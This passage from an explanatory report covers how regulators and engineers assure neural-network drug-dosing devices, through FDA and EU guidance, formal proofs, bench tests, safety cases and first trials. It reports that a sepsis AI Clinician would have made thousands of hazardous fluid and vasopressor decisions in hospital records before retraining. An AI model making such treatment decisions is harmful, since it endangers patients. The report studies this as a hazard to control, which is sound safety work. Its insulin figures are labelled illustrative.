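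The closed-loop guidance comes closer in a short section on analytical methods, which use a mathematical model of the patient to assess a device's performance, stability and robustness. Its example is from classical control theory, but the vancomycin proof would also fit the description. A manufacturer who uses such a method should explain why it suits the device, how its simplifying assumptions limit its predictions, and how the device's safety features compensate for those limits. For the vancomycin proof, the explanation would have to cover the single compartment and the fixed value of K.

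The FDA also suggests building limits on treatment into the device. An engineer could turn each suggestion into a property of the insulin network or of the whole loop (the numbers here are invented):

| Limit to consider | Version for the insulin device | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest delivery | No dose is above 1.5 units | A verifier, applied to the network alone |
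| Total delivery over time, including drug that has not yet acted | Active insulin plus the new dose never exceeds 6 units | A verifier, because active insulin is one of the network's inputs |
| Rate of change | No dose is more than 0.3 units above the last one | A limiter in ordinary code, because the network does not receive the last dose |
| Overshoot | A correction never takes glucose below 70 mg/dL | A proof that includes a patient model, or HIL tests |

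The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommends static analysis of all software in the pump, which means examining the source code without running it. The FDA's page on its pump research describes static analysis as a family of techniques for finding bugs or proving properties of code. It can catch a program that writes outside its allotted memory, for example, but it reveals little about the doses a neural network will choose. The network's code is a short loop that multiplies and adds, and the doses depend on the weights, which an ordinary static analysis tool treats as data.

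The same guidance asks manufacturers whose pumps recommend doses to write out the algorithm in symbols, define its parameters, justify it with clinical data or literature, and show that its calculations are correct. A conventional dose formula fits on one line, but writing out the Virginia network would take thousands of weights with no individual meaning. A reviewer would therefore learn more from a proof that the network's dose never exceeds a set limit than from its formula.

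FDA engineers studied formal methods in the Generic Infusion Pump Project, a collaboration with the University of Pennsylvania and the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering. Manufacturers can adapt the project's models and safety specifications to check their own pumps. Ray, Jetley and Jones (2009), two of whom worked at the FDA, discussed the "possible regulatory side benefits" of such methods. Some FDA staff therefore have experience with this kind of evidence, but the research concerned conventional software and does not commit reviewers to accepting a proof.

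### The guidance on AI devices

FDA (2025), the main document on machine-learning devices, was published as a draft on 7 January 2025 and was still a draft in October 2026. It was on the FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has now made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027.

Under the draft, manufacturers should state that the device uses AI, describe its inputs, outputs and degree of automation, and check its performance in different groups of patients. They should also consider how performance could change after launch, for instance if a hospital's new scanner produces different images. The draft adds to FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), which covers the software documents in an application.

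The draft also clarifies the term "validation," which causes confusion in applications. Machine-learning engineers often use it to mean tuning a model during training, while in device regulation it means showing that the finished device suits its intended use. A team that reports "validation accuracy" from tuning data may therefore appear to have shown that its device is suitable when it has not.

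Most Class II devices reach the US market through a *510(k)* submission, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under the draft, an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI if, among other conditions, it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A network that copies an existing insulin algorithm looks like a good candidate, but it raises the new question of how far its doses can differ from the original's. A proved limit on that difference would answer the question directly.

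The FDA may ask less of some software in the future. In January 2026, it updated its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions, and the law firm Arnold & Porter expects that more AI tools will be able to reach users without FDA review (*FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). The firm also reports that Commissioner Makary planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's digital-health guidances and take AI policy in a "deregulatory direction", with more emphasis on monitoring after launch. Monitoring suits a program that flags scans for a radiologist much better than one that doses insulin, because the first sign of a fault in an insulin program could be severely low blood sugar.

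### Permission for a first trial

In the United States, developers need an *investigational device exemption* (IDE) from the FDA and approval from an ethics board before they can start a human trial of a device that poses a significant risk. Bench tests, simulations and proofs probably matter most at this stage, because the developers have little or no clinical data. The FDA notes that many of its closed-loop recommendations can also support an IDE application.

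The two Virginia networks passed this stage. Their clearance probably did not depend on a mathematical guarantee, because Castillo and colleagues describe one as still needed for such networks. The FDA keeps these applications confidential, so outsiders cannot rule out that another developer has submitted a proof and that a reviewer gave it weight.

### Changing a network after approval

Changes to software are a common source of faults. In its 2002 guidance, the FDA reports that software failures caused 242 of the 3,140 device recalls it analysed from 1992 to 1998, and that 192 of these came from changes made after the first release. Manufacturers of infusion pumps normally need a new clearance before changing the device, because the FDA expects most modifications to require a new 510(k).

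Developers may want to retrain machine-learning devices often, which is awkward if each change needs a new submission. In 2022, Congress gave manufacturers the option of a *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer describes future changes in its application and, once the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without a new submission. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) covers the first final guidance for AI devices. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

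Formal verification suits these plans well because it can serve as a fixed test for every new version. Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain the insulin network each year on new patients' data. Its plan could keep the network's size and inputs the same and permit a release only if:

1. A verifier proves the original dose ceiling for the new weights, with a timeout counting as a failure.
2. The converted copy on the pump's chip matches the new network within the margin that the proof leaves.
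3. On recorded data from earlier trials, the new doses differ from the old ones by no more than a stated amount.
4. The device passes the same bench tests as before.

The first check cannot show that the new network controls glucose better, so the plan would also need a clinical measure. The third check could block real improvements if the permitted difference is too small. The manufacturer and the FDA can agree on such numbers once, before anyone knows how the new version performs.

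### The evidence behind one approval

The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence for many of the devices it authorises. One example for a machine-learning device is the 2018 decision summary for IDx-DR (DEN180001). IDx-DR reads photographs of the retina and reports whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy, a disease of the eye's blood vessels, without a doctor having to interpret the images.

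The evidence includes software and cybersecurity documentation, tests of whether staff could use the device, and a clinical study of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, but no formal proof of robustness. In the study, the device was right for 89.5% of participants without the disease and 87.4% of those with it, missing 25 of the 198 whose results could be analysed.

The decision also created special controls for later devices of this type. These controls require data on how results vary with the operator and the camera. Such data are the practical counterpart of a robustness proof and are probably more useful for this device.

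### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation legally requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account risk management, verification and validation. Their technical file must summarise the results of all verification and testing, including tests in a simulated or actual user environment, and must address every hardware configuration. For all but the lowest-risk software, a *notified body* (an independent organisation designated by an EU country) assesses the manufacturer's evidence.

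The regulation prescribes no verification method, so a manufacturer may include a proof. Expectations could also rise without a change in the law because of the phrase "state of the art". If most makers of small dosing networks began to prove that their networks cannot exceed a maximum dose, a notified body could reasonably ask the others why they had not.

The EU's AI Act, also binding, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. Article 15 requires such systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, and the instructions must state the accuracy figures. "Robust" here means resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which is much broader than the property a verifier checks. Manufacturers can achieve it with backup systems. The act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027.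 In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should check the amended act for the current date.

Since 2024, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run AI Airlock, a sandbox in which the agency and manufacturers use real products to work out what evidence a new kind of AI device needs. One question is how to detect invented statements in generated text. Taking part does not amount to approval. A team with a formally verified dosing network would be a useful participant, since nobody has yet established publicly how a regulator should review the proof behind such a device.

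### What the standards add

US and European regulators rely on technical standards for much of the detail. The most relevant are IEC 62304, ISO 14971, IEC 60601-1-10 and ISO/IEC 24029-2.

| Standard | Subject | Bearing on proofs and bench tests |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Life cycle of medical-device software | Stricter steps for software whose failure could do more harm. Engineers usually verify by testing, but can add proofs. |
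| ISO 14971 | Risk management | Each hazard needs a control and evidence that the control works. A proved property can be part of that evidence. |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Closed-loop controllers | Covers fallback modes, alarms, data logging and the controller's responses, which engineers mostly check on a bench. |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for the robustness of neural networks | Describes how to choose and apply the methods. It is not specific to medicine. |

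Malhotra and colleagues suggest a use for formal methods at each stage of the IEC 62304 process. Their best idea concerns the release stage, where manufacturers already list every known defect and justify leaving it in. They would add the properties that nobody managed to prove, so a reviewer could see where the remaining risk lies.

They also argue that after a change, engineers only have to redo the proofs that the change breaks. This is realistic for conventional software, where a change may affect one function out of hundreds, but not for a neural network, because retraining can alter every weight.

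### Should regulators ask for more?

The main argument for requiring proofs is that tests cover only the situations engineers think of. Malhotra and colleagues give examples from other industries. Canada's nuclear regulator accepted mathematical proof as part of the evidence for the shutdown software at the Darlington power station. Developers of a system that advises helicopter crews landing on moving warships wrote about 9,000 proofs on its code and found them more efficient than testing at catching faults. Before NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe, formal analysis of its control software found five timing faults that the developers believed testing would have missed. A fault of the same kind later interrupted the probe's operations in flight.

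All of these were conventional programs with detailed specifications, so they are better evidence for proofs about a pump's alarms and dose limiter than for proofs about a neural network. The case for neural-network proofs is stronger when the network is as small as the aircraft networks that verifiers now handle completely.

Companies have long avoided formal methods because they consider them too complex and slow. Heena Purkait, a project manager at Fresenius Medical Care who contributed to the paper by Malhotra and colleagues, writes that it is hard to persuade people who are judged on delivery dates instead of defect rates. The wider complaint is that heavy or unclear rules keep useful devices from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, responding to an FDA discussion paper in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warns that a poorly calibrated framework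 could delay access, discourage investment and let foreign competitors take the lead. It supports the discussion paper's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

Industry does not oppose every new rule. Manufacturers asked the FDA to broaden the scope of its draft closed-loop guidance, according to FDAnews' *Devicemakers Call for Changes in FDA Guidance on Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Systems*. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the final version included more examples of devices and risks at their request. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices drew 48 submissions, and some commenters questioned whether it should cover every kind of AI or only the advanced kinds, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*.

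A better objection is that a general requirement would encourage companies to look for properties their networks already satisfy, as the Virginia researchers did when they adjusted thresholds until the verifier succeeded. Regulators would then receive many valid proofs with little clinical meaning. Devices that read scans or write text could not meet the requirement, because their most important properties have no formula.

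A narrow requirement would avoid most of these problems. For learned controllers that deliver a drug without a person approving each dose, the FDA could add a special control with two ways to comply. The manufacturer could prove that the network on the finished device never exceeds a dose limit that clinicians set in advance, or put a verified dose limiter after the network. For a drug like vancomycin, the second option would cost little even for a start-up. For insulin, the FDA would also have to decide how much extra insulin a faulty network may deliver.

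## Combining proofs, bench tests and trials in one safety argument

Proving a limit on the network's dose, or adding a limiter after the network, addresses the safety of only one part of the device. A *safety case* connects that result to the rest of the device in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear, rail and defence projects must have a safety case, and so must health IT systems in the English health service, according to *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025). The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps suggests that manufacturers submit one too, according to Bagheri and colleagues.

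### The parts of a safety case

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a simple example for an insulin pump. The top *claim* is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The *context* defines the terms of that claim. A design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the manufacturer has reduced every risk to as low as reasonably practicable.

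The *argument* then splits the claim into smaller ones, one for each hazard: low glucose, high glucose and infection. Developers keep splitting until they can support each claim directly with *evidence*, such as a test report or a proof. *Assumptions* are statements that the argument needs but does not support, for example that wearers change the tubing on time.

A safety argument as a whole is not a proof, even when a verifier has proved some of the formulas it relies on, because nobody can prove that its list of hazards is complete. In Hawkins's example, the list omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard known from earlier pumps, so the developers have to add a fourth claim.

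### AMLAS, a method for learned components

In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Translate them into requirements on the model.
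3. Collect data and justify that they suit those requirements.
4. Train the model and record the choices made along the way.
5. Verify the model by testing, formal verification or both, independently of the people who trained it.
6. Install the model on its real hardware and test the whole system.

Each stage ends with a written part of the safety argument. The full process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the process to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds advice for manufacturers of medical products.

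For a proof, AMLAS requires developers to justify that the formula expresses the safety requirement, that the mathematical model represents the real network, and that every assumption about the device and its surroundings is valid. It does not explain how to justify those assumptions or how to show that a test platform resembles the real device. These gaps matter most when developers combine proofs with bench tests, because one kind of evidence has to support the assumptions behind the other.

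AMLAS covers only the learned component and concentrates on models trained on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to programs that learn from rewards, using a small wheeled vehicle as the example. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* notes that arguments of this type do not fully cover how clinicians interact with a device. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the whole system rather than the learned component.

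### A clinical example: treating sepsis

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a program that learned from hospital records to recommend fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Clinicians helped define four hazardous decisions, including giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure and giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

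In 984,269 intensive care records, doctors had made one of these hazardous decisions 21,489 times (2.2%), and the AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times. The researchers then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Its count fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' count.

This is a good example of a hazard leading to a design change, but the safety evidence is modest. The counts come from the training data. Some decisions labelled hazardous may also have been right, because the records do not always show why a doctor tolerated a low pressure, and some dying patients probably remained in the data.

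A penalty also only discourages a decision without preventing it. A limiter that refused the maximum vasopressor dose at high blood pressure would have eliminated that hazard without retraining. The limiter would also need to enforce a minimum dose to prevent undertreatment. Festor and colleagues did not include clinical testing, and say that their approach is necessary but not sufficient.

### A safety case for the insulin network

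The insulin network with a dose limiter is a fuller example. The top claim is that the device is acceptably safe for a first trial in ten adults with type 1 diabetes, with staff present throughout. Every figure in the table is illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence assumes | What tests that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network proposes no insulin at any sensor reading up to 80.5 mg/dL | A verifier's proof about the reference network | The copy on the pump's chip also proposes none | Side-by-side runs on the chip |
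| The device gives no insulin when true glucose is below 70 mg/dL | The proof above, since 70 × 1.15 = 80.5 | The sensor never reads more than 15% too high | Sensors in solutions of known glucose, then blood tests in people |
| The network adds at most 3 units in any three hours to what a simple controller would give | A proof about the limiter's code | The pump's records match the insulin it delivers | Weighing the pump's output on the bench |
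| Three extra units do not cause a severe low | Simulated patients in HIL tests | One unit lowers a participant's glucose by at most 40 mg/dL | Each participant's records before the trial, and a second patient model |
| The device stops the insulin and sounds an alarm if the sensor fails | Faults injected on the bench | The engineers tried every important fault | Incident reports from similar devices, and outside review |

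The last column is the most important for combining the evidence. For example, the proof about the limiter does not establish whether the pump delivers the amount it records, but weighing the delivered fluid on a laboratory balance can.

The column also affects who can join the trial. If someone's glucose falls by 60 mg/dL per unit, three extra units could lower it by 180 mg/dL instead of 120. The researchers would have to exclude that person or reduce the allowance to two units.

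### When a measurement breaks a link

Suppose the bench tests find that the sensor can read up to 22% too high in the first hour after insertion. The proof is still correct, because it concerns readings, but it no longer supports the claim about true glucose in that hour. A true value of 69 could appear as 84, a reading at which the network may propose insulin. To restore the link, the proof or the limiter has to cover readings up to 70 × 1.22 = 85.4. The developers have three options:

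- **Widen the domain.** They can try to prove that the network proposes no insulin at any reading up to 86. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they have to retrain. The stricter rule would also apply on the sensor's later days, when nobody needs it.
- **Lock the network out at start-up.** If a sensor lasts ten days, a one-hour lockout affects 0.4% of the time. A person who needs 1 unit an hour and receives none would end up about 40 mg/dL higher.
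- **Tighten the limiter.** For the first hour, the limiter can block all insulin at readings up to 86, whatever the network proposes. This takes a few lines of code, but the device must know when the wearer inserted the sensor, so the safety case gains an assumption to test.

The tighter limiter looks best here because it leaves the network and its proof unchanged. A stable error of this size is also less dangerous than it may sound, because if the controller aims for 100 mg/dL and the sensor reads 22% too high, true glucose settles at about 82 mg/dL.

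Real sensors are messier than the example and tend to be less accurate on the first day. In *Accuracy and Safety of Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring*, 73% to 77% of first-day readings fell within the usual accuracy band, compared with about 85% to 94% on later days. *Accuracy and Reliability of Intermittent Scanning and Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* reports an average error of 13.6% on the first day and 10.4% afterwards. In an older trial, *Sensor Life and Overnight Closed Loop*, the average error was 19.8% on the first night and 13.7% on the third or fourth. If the lower accuracy lasts a day, a lockout would affect a tenth of the wearing time.

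The accuracy band allows an error of 15% at higher glucose but 15 mg/dL at low glucose. A reading of 85 mg/dL therefore counts as accurate when the true value is 70, although it is 21% too high. A developer who copied "15%" from a sensor's data sheet into the proof would underestimate the possible error at low glucose, where overdoses are most dangerous.

Even on the sensor's best days, at least 6% of readings fell outside the band, so no realistic error limit covers every reading. The developers could say that the claim holds whenever the sensor is within its stated error, estimate how often it is not, and rely on another safeguard for those periods, such as regular blood tests in a first trial.

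As a related safeguard, Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, suggest using verified regions as run-time guards. The device would follow the network only when its inputs lie inside the region that the proof covers, and otherwise switch to the simple controller. This would catch a glucose reading of 420, but not a wrong reading of 84, which looks normal.

### Why the evidence does not add up

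A proof, a successful bench test and good simulation results are often closer to one reason to trust a device than to three. If the proof about repeated doses, the simulations and the bench all use the same patient model, an error in that model can make all of them wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that a proof and a bench test each have a 5% chance of wrongly supporting the device. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if 4 of those 5 percentage points come from a flaw in a patient model that both rely on, the chance that both are wrong is about 4%, so adding the bench test reduces the risk by only a fifth.

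Chains of evidence have a different weakness, which is that the doubts about each assumption can add up. If a claim rests on five assumptions and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 5%. Adding evidence for the best-supported assumption barely changes this figure.

The patient model is the most obvious shared dependency, but there are others. In the insulin example, the network and the limiter's simple controller share a sensor, so one wrong reading can cause errors in both. The proof and the tests may take the same wrong threshold from one requirements document, or one engineer may have written both the property file and the expected test results. It helps to list every assumption in the safety argument alongside the evidence that depends on it. An assumption that many pieces of evidence depend on deserves an independent check, such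 as a bench patient from a different research group or data from real patients.

Assigning a single probability to the whole argument is hard. Bagheri and colleagues list combining uncertainty from training, testing and verification as an open problem. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) also reports poor handling of uncertainty as a criticism of safety cases. Until someone solves this, developers should be suspicious of a safety case that ends in one overall probability.

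### What to redo after a change

AMLAS requires developers to repeat its deployment stage for every update. How much of the rest they must repeat depends on which assumptions the change affects:

| Change | Redo | Still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | The proof about the network, the comparison on the pump's chip, and the simulated patients and HIL runs | The limiter's proof, the sensor measurements, and the tests of pump delivery |
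| New sensor | Accuracy for each hour and day of wear, the link from readings to true glucose, HIL runs with the new sensor's delay, and the sensor-fault tests | The network's proof as a statement about readings, the limiter's proof, and the comparison on the chip |
| New chip | The comparison with the reference network, timing, the limiter's tests, and the HIL fault tests | The reference network's proof and the sensor measurements |

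A new sensor is the easiest change to underestimate because the software stays the same and every proof remains true. But if the new sensor can read 20% too high, the network needs to propose no insulin at readings up to 84, and nobody has proved that it does. The new readings may also lag further behind blood glucose or be noisier than the training data.

After the model is retrained, earlier trials still provide evidence about the sensor, the pump and how people respond to alarms, but much less about the doses. A change control plan can set in advance which checks to repeat.

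Evidence can also become outdated without any deliberate change by the manufacturer, for example if a supplier alters the sensor's adhesive or wearers start using the device during pregnancy. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published methods, describes arrangements in which monitoring a deployed system triggers the collection of new evidence and another safety evaluation. For the insulin device, the trigger could be blood tests that differ from the sensor by more than 15% twice in one day. Hawkins adds that the manufacturer may have to restrict or stop use of the device while engineers assess the problem.

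### From the argument to a first trial

Supervision is one of the controls in the safety case for the ten-person trial. Suppose staff test each participant's blood every 30 minutes and keep glucose drinks and glucagon, a drug that raises glucose, within reach. A sensor that reads 200 at a true value of 100 could then cause wrong doses for at most half an hour, or six doses. With a ceiling of 1.5 units per dose, the total is at most 9 units. That is still dangerous, but insulin acts slowly enough for staff to stop the pump and give sugar. At home, unsupervised, the same error could continue overnight, so the evidence may be strong enough for the hotel trial but not for home use.

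The first trial also tests the safety case. Researchers can compare sensor readings with blood tests in real people, check how much a unit of insulin lowers each participant's glucose, and see how often the limiter acts. Before the trial starts, they should state which results would stop it or require a revised argument.

With only ten participants, the trial cannot show that severe lows are rare, since the risk could be as high as 26% even if no participant had one. It also cannot show that the network treats diabetes better than existing devices. If time in range varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standard comparison needs about 63 people per group to detect a 5-point improvement reliably. The safety case for the first trial therefore only has to show that the risk is acceptable and some benefit is plausible, while larger trials have to establish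 the benefit.

This sequence has barely begun for neural insulin controllers. The six adults who used the miniature Virginia network at home had remote safety monitoring. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review that describes their trial, found only seven randomized trials of any AI-assisted insulin system and calls for larger and longer ones.

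A device that reads images can follow a similar path. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, three NHS sites first worked without AI. Pathologists then recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the program's output, and only later did the program take a larger role. The study covered 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them with AI.

Regulatory approval does not complete the argument either, because new hazards can arise from how a hospital fits a device into its work. Jia and colleagues therefore wrote a separate safety case for the use of this program at one of the hospitals. The FDA had approved the cancer-detection part only as a second reader, while the European approvals also allowed pathologists to use it during their first reading.

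### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *NYTimes*, a 2014 mailing-list discussion of a newspaper article, that people who set out to argue that a device is safe tend to collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest, and that reviewers have the same bias. Leveson prefers rules based on past experience, and argued in a follow-up message that a required process avoids the bias because companies do not choose which information to give the regulator.

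The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Hawkins quotes the official review, which found that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise. The review also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss, so both critics and supporters of safety cases can cite the example.

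Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is a real risk, but they disagree about the remedy. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, call the risk credible, and Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes research suggesting that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to write. In a review of Leveson's *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson's remedy is rigorous challenge by a well-qualified regulator. Wilkinson helped develop Britain's offshore safety-case rules, so this is not a neutral view. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another mailing-list discussion, had seen no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. That is one person's experience, and Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that few rigorous studies have examined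 whether safety cases work.

Hawkins proposes that developers challenge their own argument at every step by writing down what could make each claim false. They then rebut the challenge, change the design, or add evidence or monitoring. They record each challenge and their response, and independent reviewers look for what they missed. This is sensible, although the developers still choose which challenges to write down.

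Leveson's alternative is hard to apply to a neural dosing controller because regulators have almost no experience on which to base detailed rules. A required process would not remove the bias either, since developers can follow every step of a verification procedure and still tune the thresholds, as with the Virginia glucose predictor. A verifier does help, because it searches for a counterexample even when its users hope for a proof. The remaining bias is in the choice of which property to verify and over what domain, so outsiders should examine those choices first.

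Manufacturers could also measure how well their reviewers resist the bias by planting ten known errors in a copy of the safety case, such as a swapped unit or a test report for the wrong software version, and counting how many the reviewers find. Reviewers who find only three have probably missed many of the real errors too.

### A reviewer's questions

A reviewer can work through these questions in order, since a bad answer to an early one can make the later evidence irrelevant.

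| Question | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. What is the claim, for which patients and in what setting? | The claim is just "the device is safe", or the evidence comes from adults and the claim includes children. |
| 2. Where did the list of hazards come from? | It omits a hazard that users of similar devices have already reported. |
| 3. Who chose each threshold, and when? | The number changed after the first verification run, and nobody recorded a clinical reason. |
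| 4. Does the formula express the requirement? | A network that always proposes the same dose would pass every property. |
| 5. Which inputs does the proof cover, and what does the device do with others? | The limits of the domain are the smallest and largest values in the training data, with no stated response outside them. |
| 6. Is the proved network the one in the device? | The weights file in the proof report differs from the file the manufacturer converted for the pump. |
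| 7. What does each piece of evidence assume, and what tests that assumption? | The check on a simulator's result is another run of the same simulator. |
| 8. Which tests failed, and which proofs timed out? | The manufacturer reports no failures at all. |
| 9. What happens if an assumption fails during use? | The device has no way to detect the failure, or nobody has the authority to stop the trial. |
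| 10. Who tried to prove the argument wrong? | Only the developers raised challenges, and they rebutted every one without changing the design. |
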